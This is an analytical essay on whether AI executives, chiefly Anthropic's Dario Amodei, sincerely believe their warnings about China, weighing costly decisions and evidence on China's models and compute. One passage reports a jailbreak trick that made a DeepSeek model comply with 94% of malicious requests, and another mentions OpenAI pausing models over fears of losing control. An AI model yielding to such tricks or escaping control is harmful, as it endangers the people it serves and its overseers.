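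Belief explains Anthropic's position better than commercial interest does, and it probably came first. The founders worried about dangerous AI before they had a company, and people who think a dangerous model can't be taken back after release will naturally sell access to theirs and keep the weights. At Nvidia, the business came first, since Huang had been selling chips for decades before anyone asked him about Chinese AI. OpenAI's position also seems to have followed its business, because it began as a nonprofit that promised to share its work and grew more closed as its models became expensive and valuable.

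A belief that predates a commercial interest can still be influenced by it later, though. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion. Nearly all of that depends on customers not being able to get something as good for free, so it would now be very expensive for Amodei to decide that open models are safe.

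## Has anyone paid a price for their position on China?

Of the frontier labs, Anthropic has the best-documented losses from its political positions. It turned away Chinese-owned customers, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked chip sales that one of its investors wanted to make, and the government blacklisted it after it refused the Pentagon's terms. How much each loss reveals about Amodei's beliefs depends on what he expected to lose when he acted and what Anthropic could gain.

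### Criticizing an investor's sales

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said it was "crazy" to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He was criticizing both the president, who had approved the sales a few weeks earlier in return for a 25% cut for the government, and Nvidia, which supplied some of Anthropic's chips. Two months before Davos, Microsoft and Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026*.

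Jensen Huang answered on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April, calling the comparison "lunacy" and saying the controls made American chipmakers concede a huge market "all for the benefit of one company", by which he seems to have meant Anthropic. The administration kept its policy. In late February an official said that Nvidia hadn't yet sold any H200s to China, according to Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*. Particle.news' *Jensen Huang Defends China Chip Sales* reported that the government was allowing limited sales by April.

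It is hard to find anything that Amodei lost by speaking out. Reports in April put Nvidia's stake in Anthropic at about $10 billion, so Nvidia evidently did not withdraw its investment. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* mentions a fear that Nvidia might punish critics by allocating them fewer chips, though Huang denies that this happens. Nvidia knew Amodei's views when it agreed to invest. He had defended chip controls in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) was already describing a war of words between him and Huang that summer. He could reasonably expect Nvidia to tolerate another attack, even a much harsher one. If he saw a 5% chance (an invented figure) of losing $10 billion, his expected cost was $500 million, or less if other investors would have replaced the money.

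Anthropic could also gain from the controls. They hold back Chinese competitors, and chips that don't go to China may go to American labs instead. By the spring, customer demand was straining Anthropic's supply of computing power, and the company had rented a large data center tied to Musk's businesses, according to Particle.news. (Huang says American labs already get the first chance to buy Nvidia's newest chips, which would make this gain smaller.)

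But other companies would gain in the same way. ChinaTalk reviewed the layers of the AI industry and concluded that only Nvidia and AMD profit from exporting AI chips to China. It expressed surprise that more companies hadn't backed limits in Congress. Perhaps they feared Nvidia or the White House, or were content to let Anthropic take the blame. In either case, they thought speaking out was risky, and Amodei did it anyway. They may instead have thought the controls would do little for their business, but then the controls would presumably do little for Anthropic's either. Because Amodei took a risk, his Davos remarks are modest evidence that he believes what he says about chips, though he doesn't seem to have suffered a loss.

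### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic didn't offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country, wherever the company operated. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who spent 15 years with international firms in China, called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

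An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Amodei later put the figure at "several hundred million dollars", in a statement defending Anthropic's patriotism to the Pentagon. Neither man said how the figure was calculated or what period it covered. If the loss was $300 million a year, it was about 6% of Anthropic's revenue at the time. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reported that the company expected to lose some of that business to rivals. Cook thought the immediate effect might be modest, because large Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models. Anthropic may also have kept some of the revenue. The *Financial Times* later found that companies including Ant Financial had kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud providers and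 other workarounds, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic has been trying to close those routes too.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the rule. In its announcement, it warned that these customers could use distillation to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. That competition could cost Anthropic more revenue than the customers brought in.

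That explains only part of the rule. Anthropic could have protected itself from copying by closing only suspicious accounts, but it also gave up Chinese-owned customers that may only have wanted help with code or customer service. The rule was also a poor defense against the copying Anthropic later described, since the Chinese labs it accused had used fraudulent accounts and resellers. So the company gave up more revenue than it needed to for commercial protection. This is the best evidence in its record of a conviction about China in particular, even if the cost was at the low end of the estimates.

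### The break with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive decision had little to do with China. Anthropic was the first frontier lab on the Pentagon's classified networks, where analysts and planners used Claude for intelligence, operational planning and cyber operations. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. The main dates come from Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and from Weinger's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

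| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept |
| February 26 | Amodei refuses |
| February 27 | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Claude; OpenAI and the Pentagon announce a deal |
| March 3–6 | Hegseth formally labels Anthropic a supply chain risk; the Pentagon orders its products removed within 180 days |
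| August 27 | A judge in San Francisco strikes down one version of the label and blocks Trump's ban |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds a second version, made under a different law, by 2 to 1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Amodei gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run them, though he thought they might one day be critical to national defense. He said the Pentagon had declined his offer to work together on the problem.

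The Pentagon held that the user of a tool is responsible for using it legally, and that a supplier shouldn't decide which missions it is used for. Hegseth also argued that Anthropic's restrictions could make a model stop working mid-operation. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government was illegally punishing a critic. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labeling it a danger, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument, writing of a "deeply sobering prospect". *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) reported on November 20 that the petition was still pending, and Morse expected the full court to take the case.

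Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company has an obvious reason to give a court a high figure, and the news reports don't break the number down. It warned investors in its prospectus that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protections, as Nolan reported, and that the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ended.

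Amodei's expectations in February matter more than the eventual cost. He knew he was probably giving up Anthropic's Pentagon contract, which was small relative to its revenue. He also knew the Pentagon had threatened to apply the supply chain label, which he described as reserved for American adversaries, and to use a wartime production law to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. But he thought the label would have a narrow effect. On March 5, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that it covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and left "the vast majority" of customers unaffected. So he probably expected Anthropic to lose considerably more than the contract, but much less than billions of dollars.

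The refusal still counts heavily against the idea that Anthropic warns about China to win defense work. A company with that motive would have signed. Platformer (whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted the new standard. Amodei also put future federal sales at risk, less than a year after Anthropic had urged the government to add AI to the work of every office. Even after the blacklisting, he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon could replace it, so he wasn't refusing to work with the military in general.

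OpenAI's deal is weak evidence of whether Altman believes his warnings. OpenAI gained a customer on the day its competitor lost one, and according to Amodei, it later called its own announcement confusing. A lab that only wanted contracts would have taken the deal, but so would one whose leaders sincerely thought that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI, or that American forces needed the best models to deter China.

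### Did the publicity repay the cost?

The Intercept wrote that the dispute gave Anthropic "a killer marketing advantage" by making it look more principled than OpenAI or Google. The timing of Anthropic's growth fits that claim. Its annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May, and that month it passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI startup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

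Most of that growth probably had other causes, above all demand for Anthropic's coding tools. The quarrel with Hegseth may have won the company some consumers and job applicants, but it is very unlikely to have tripled sales. Anthropic could still have lost billions, as it claims, because revenue might have risen even faster without the label.

Amodei could have foreseen some of the benefit, though. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and customers and employees who chose it for that reason might have left if it had given in. Refusing therefore hurt Anthropic less, on balance, than it would have hurt xAI. Even so, it would have been strange for a purely commercial executive to bet, just months before the company went public, that goodwill would outweigh the federal government's open hostility. I think the incentives made refusal less damaging than it looked, but still unattractive.

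On the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic dropped an older promise not to train more capable models without proven safety measures in place. Platformer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, effectively told *Time* that the promise had come to feel like unilateral disarmament. Although Amodei was willing to lose a customer over surveillance and weapons, the company was not willing to fall behind its competitors to keep that promise.

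### When the government restricted Claude

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Zhou, Anthropic suspended access for every customer and restored it only when the government lifted the restrictions. Critics blamed the company's own warnings. The *Financial Times* found that words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up five of every thousand words Anthropic published in 2026, compared with 0.6 at OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Huang had advised tech leaders in March that "warning is good, scaring is less good" when he was asked about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

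The restrictions threatened sales to customers around the world, which are more valuable than defense contracts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on those customers adopting their best models, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explained. But Anthropic didn't choose the restrictions and may not have seen them coming, so they aren't evidence of what Amodei believes. His behavior afterward is slightly more informative. In July, knowing that Washington could apply export controls to his own products, he again asked for tighter controls on chips and mandatory tests for models.

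### What the other labs have given up

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either. In July 2024, the month of Altman's "no third option" column, it began blocking developers there from using its models directly. That must have cost it some revenue, but the amount isn't public, and Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI may have lost far more in 2026 by pausing work on its most capable models, but it did so because it feared losing control of them. A leader who thought a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe would have been slower to pause.

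Google gave up a large share of a growing market in 2010, when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong after hackers attacked the accounts of human rights activists. But that was long before the current argument about AI, and by 2018 the company was developing a censored search engine for China, which it later abandoned. Google is not known to have lost comparable business over its recent statements that democracies should lead in AI.

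Meta has made no clear sacrifice over China. Beijing kept Facebook out while Zuckerberg was trying to get in, so the company had no market there to give up. Meta does sell advertising to Chinese companies that want customers abroad, and they supplied roughly a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Giving up some of that money would be a costly signal of conviction. Microsoft isn't known to have made such a sacrifice either, and Chinese companies reportedly used its Azure cloud as one way around Anthropic's ban.

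These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic announced its ban and an executive told a newspaper what it would cost, but if another company quietly turned down a Chinese customer, outsiders wouldn't know. Google, Meta and Microsoft also talk less about the danger of Chinese AI than Anthropic does, so they have less need to show they mean it by giving up business. Nvidia has lost more business in China than any lab, but the US government imposed that loss and Huang has fought it, so it isn't evidence of what he believes about China.

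### Conviction about what?

Refusing the Pentagon's terms can be strong evidence that an executive sincerely objects to AI surveillance of Americans without being evidence that he sincerely fears China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive who really objects to the surveillance would refuse the terms 60% of the time, and one who doesn't care would refuse 10% of the time. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the objection is sincere by six. But an executive who sincerely fears Beijing might refuse the terms to keep American democracy worth defending, or accept them to give American forces the best model. One who only pretends to fear Beijing could also do either. If both would refuse 30% of the time, a refusal doesn't change the odds that the fear is sincere.

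The dispute does bear on one version of the China argument, the worry about what a government could do to its own people with powerful AI. Amodei applied that worry to his own government when it was expensive to do so. An executive who used it only to attack China would have avoided that. But his rule against mass surveillance protects only Americans, and he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. That may help explain how he could take money from Abu Dhabi's rulers.

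A company's sacrifice for one policy does not show that it is sincere about others. Anthropic lost revenue by turning away Chinese-owned customers, so officials have some reason to think it means what it says about China's access to Claude. But it gives up nothing when it asks Washington to punish Chinese companies for distillation, so the lost revenue should not make officials more inclined to believe its warnings on that subject.

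## Do the claims fit what is known about China's AI effort?

A leader who fears China has a reason to get the facts right, because a mistaken picture would lead Washington to guard against the wrong thing, while one who only wants a subsidy or lighter regulation just needs to persuade officials. Accuracy is therefore some evidence of sincerity, though sincere people make mistakes and a careful lobbyist can stick to true statements. The direction of the mistakes matters more. Honest errors should sometimes make China look too weak, and they should shrink as better information arrives. If a leader's errors always help the company and persist after evidence contradicts them, motivated belief or salesmanship is more likely.

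### Is China racing to AGI?

The April 2026 paper *When the Chips Are Down*, by Cambridge AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, makes the most direct case that the race story is largely American. The paper traces how technology companies and investors used that story to advance their policies. One co-author, Yi-Ling Liu, wrote the Transformer article based on this work.

Liu points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across industry, most urgently to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which Liu considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Private spending is also low by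 American standards. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese lab, had raised about $2 billion, including its share offering, which is less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI.

Several China specialists agree. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* called the two-sided race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" in September 2025. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, argues that the word "race" obscures the two countries' quite different goals and strategies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea to Washington, where a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI became a worry about China reaching AGI first.

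The best-documented proposal for a government crash program is also American. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

The published plans are decent evidence of what Beijing wants its officials and companies to do, but a government could leave a military project out of them. The lack of pooled computing power is stronger evidence, because a huge data center is hard to hide from satellites.

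Neither fact addresses Amodei's main worry, though, because a government can take a powerful model from a company and use it without racing to build one. Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, according to Liu, and those inventions also changed the balance of military power.

China's caution may also partly result from American policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for labs with so few advanced chips and so little capital. If that is why they concentrate on adoption, a large supply of Nvidia chips could change their minds, which is an argument for the controls Amodei wants.

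### Signs of a real contest

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the executives may mean something somewhat less ambitious than "AGI" suggests in English. Even so, their companies are competing for roughly the same thing as the American labs, whatever the Chinese government intends.

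Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes what the Chinese state is already doing. The army buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with hacking. Its strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American military and then surpass it. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. In Xinjiang, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities.

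Anthropic is an interested party, but these claims are about the past and present, so other people can check them. The surveillance in Xinjiang is extensively documented. The claims support the worry about repression better than the worry about permanent military superiority, because the American military also uses AI, sometimes including Claude, for drones and hacking, as China's does.

### How close are the models?

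By the best measurements, Chinese models are a few months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. Anyone quoting the gap can therefore make it look larger or smaller by choosing the date.

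On this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so the two companies have been getting closer. Other measures are less favorable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found an average gap of four months for the best open models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain part of the difference. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out.

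In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated the gap at three to six months, according to Parekh, citing a report in The Information. They had no obvious reason to flatter American labs in an internal discussion.

All the comparisons of open models leave out the models that American labs keep to themselves, so the American lead may be larger than it looks. They also leave out closed Chinese models, and Anthropic says Chinese labs increasingly keep their best ones closed. Altman's claim that OpenAI's best unreleased model is far stronger than anything in China may well be true, but these figures can't confirm it.

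Meta's warning in 2025 that Chinese companies might set the standard for open AI has held up rather well. China is ahead among open models. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi on a different index on launch day.

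### How much computing power does China have?

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the chips inside could draw, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the racks.

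They estimated the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed that estimate.

Chip production explains most of this. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Anthropic's May paper cited a separate estimate for 2026 with the same ratio, 4%. The fuller Epoch AI report estimates that Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's if it smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce part of AI chips, in 2028.

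But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* story, put the rented capacity at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licenses for data centers in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that host advanced chips for Chinese users.

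These figures bear on two claims by people who don't share Amodei's views. Lehane was right that China is adding electricity much faster than America, and Yew and Wen think this could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). For now, though, China doesn't have enough chips to use the added electricity. OpenAI may have needed more American power plants regardless, but the comparison with China made the need seem more urgent than the evidence justified.

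In September, Huawei shelved its global rollout of AI chips because it couldn't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That shortage counts against the claim, made by defenders of chip exports and of the Gulf deals, that Chinese suppliers will take any market that American ones leave. A Gulf government that couldn't buy from Nvidia that fall would have struggled to buy much from Huawei instead, though it could still have run Chinese models on whatever chips it had.

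### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China has nothing comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has done too little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centers around the world.

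The 12-to-24-month lead is a forecast of what better policy might achieve. Anthropic described the lead in May 2026 as "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Measurements others have made since are consistent with that estimate.

Anthropic says the lead could grow because more computing power lets a lab run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and because AI itself does more and more of the research. That is plausible, but the paper contains no calculation showing why the lead would be 12 months rather than six. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could reach nine months if American labs stopped distillation completely. Distillation is only one of the routes that Anthropic wants closed, so both estimates can be right.

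The paper's scenario of Huawei data centers spreading abroad is also conditional. Anthropic thinks China could export its own chips if American ones met its needs at home. Huawei's decision to shelve its rollout is consistent with that reasoning, since the chips it might have exported were needed in China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the foreign policy think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, offers some support for the idea that American chips could meet China's needs. It says that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

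**Why Anthropic fears the Chinese Communist Party in particular.** Anthropic gives two main reasons. China is the only country besides the US with well-funded, talented labs near the frontier, and its government already uses AI for censorship, repression and hacking. The paper also argues that better AI would make this worse, because authoritarian rulers have always been limited by their need for people to watch and punish other people, and AI could remove that limit. This is a prediction, but each step of the reasoning is easy to follow.

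Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests that one side will win for good. It prefers "an ongoing contest for advantage", over adoption and global sales as well as the best models. That description is closer to what Liu and her sources say about China than to Amodei's 2024 essay, in which he hoped that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

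Anthropic didn't give up the older idea completely. In the same paper, it refers to locking in a lead and to a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", and two months later Amodei again warned of permanent military superiority. A contest with no finish line could still have a point after which one side can't recover, but Anthropic doesn't say in the paper whether it expects one.

Anthropic supports discussing AI safety with Chinese experts and says such talks are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead in AI. It offers little evidence for this. China might be more willing to bargain if it were far behind, but it might also refuse limits that would keep it there.

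Anthropic has better evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Rendall and colleagues share Anthropic's fear that a close race would make labs and governments careless. But while Anthropic wants to escape the close race by getting further ahead, Rendall and colleagues want Washington to put safety first and avoid provoking a race at all, because trying to get ahead makes everyone hurry. The disagreement depends on whether Beijing would respond to a growing American lead by negotiating or by spending much more on AI. Liu reports one small piece of evidence for the second possibility. The first line of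 Trump's AI Action Plan declared a race for "global dominance", and a participant at a Shanghai conference said this made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case.

### Which claims hold up?

The table sorts the main factual claims and forecasts that leaders have used.

| Claim | Who has made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China is far behind in advanced chips | Amodei | Well supported |
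| Chinese models are close behind American ones | Amodei, Lehane | Well supported |
| China is adding electricity much faster | Lehane, SpaceX | Well supported, but its effect on AI is disputed |
| The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Lehane | Supported as a published goal; disputed if it means a race to AGI |
| A lead in powerful AI could become lasting dominance | Amodei, as a possibility | Disputed forecast |
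| Tighter policy could bring a lead of 12 to 24 months | Anthropic | Forecast with no published calculation |
| The race is over if American labs can't train on copyrighted work | Lehane | Unsupported |
| China spends three times as much as America on AI | Wang | Unsupported for total spending |
| China had an AGI "Manhattan Project" in 2017 | Altman | Unsupported |

Wang may have meant military or government spending. If he meant total spending, the claim is very hard to reconcile with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centers.

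The dominance claim is the most important one in dispute. Amadori and colleagues explain that a growing lead isn't enough for dominance. The leader must also turn that lead into weapons that can disable a rival with little loss to itself, and keep control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who wrote the work on costly signals, as arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. Others they cite think spies would soon steal the advantage. Current evidence can't settle this, so presenting dominance as a possibility, as Amodei did in January 2025, is better supported than presenting it as a fact.

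The three unsupported claims all came from people who wanted money, contracts or legal protection from the government. Anthropic also wants things from Washington, but most of what it says about China's present abilities is accurate, and its weaker claims are forecasts that it labels as scenarios. This is modest evidence that Amodei cares more about accuracy than the others do, though he may just have a better research staff.

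### Have leaders changed their minds?

Anthropic has dropped at least one prediction. In an early pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Moonshot's progress makes that look wrong so far, and the May 2026 paper describes a lead that America could easily lose.

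Amodei blames loopholes and distillation for Chinese labs staying so close, and the part about loopholes has held up, even if he could be making an excuse for the chip controls. According to Parekh, most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centers outside China and played a vital role in training Kimi K3. Chinese executives blame the shortage of chips too, and eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that they were lowering expectations in January.

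However, he always recommends tighter controls, whether China looks strong or weak. This doesn't show bad faith, because a doctor may prescribe the same drug for a mild or a serious illness. But it means that no news about China has so far led him to give up the policy he prefers.

OpenAI's claims have changed more, but seldom because of news about China. It first warned about lost investment, then about electricity. Altman returned to the idea of cooperating with Beijing during a summer when Chinese models were doing unusually well. If he had been judging the danger mainly by China's progress, he would have become more hawkish.

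Amodei's theory can now be tested fairly. By late November the Commerce Department's rule on rented chips was in force, Nvidia had stopped selling to China, and Anthropic and OpenAI had been policing distillation much more aggressively since September. If he is right, the gap should grow well beyond nine months by 2028. If Chinese labs are still about three months behind by then, and no large new leak has been found, he should say that he overestimated what the controls could do.
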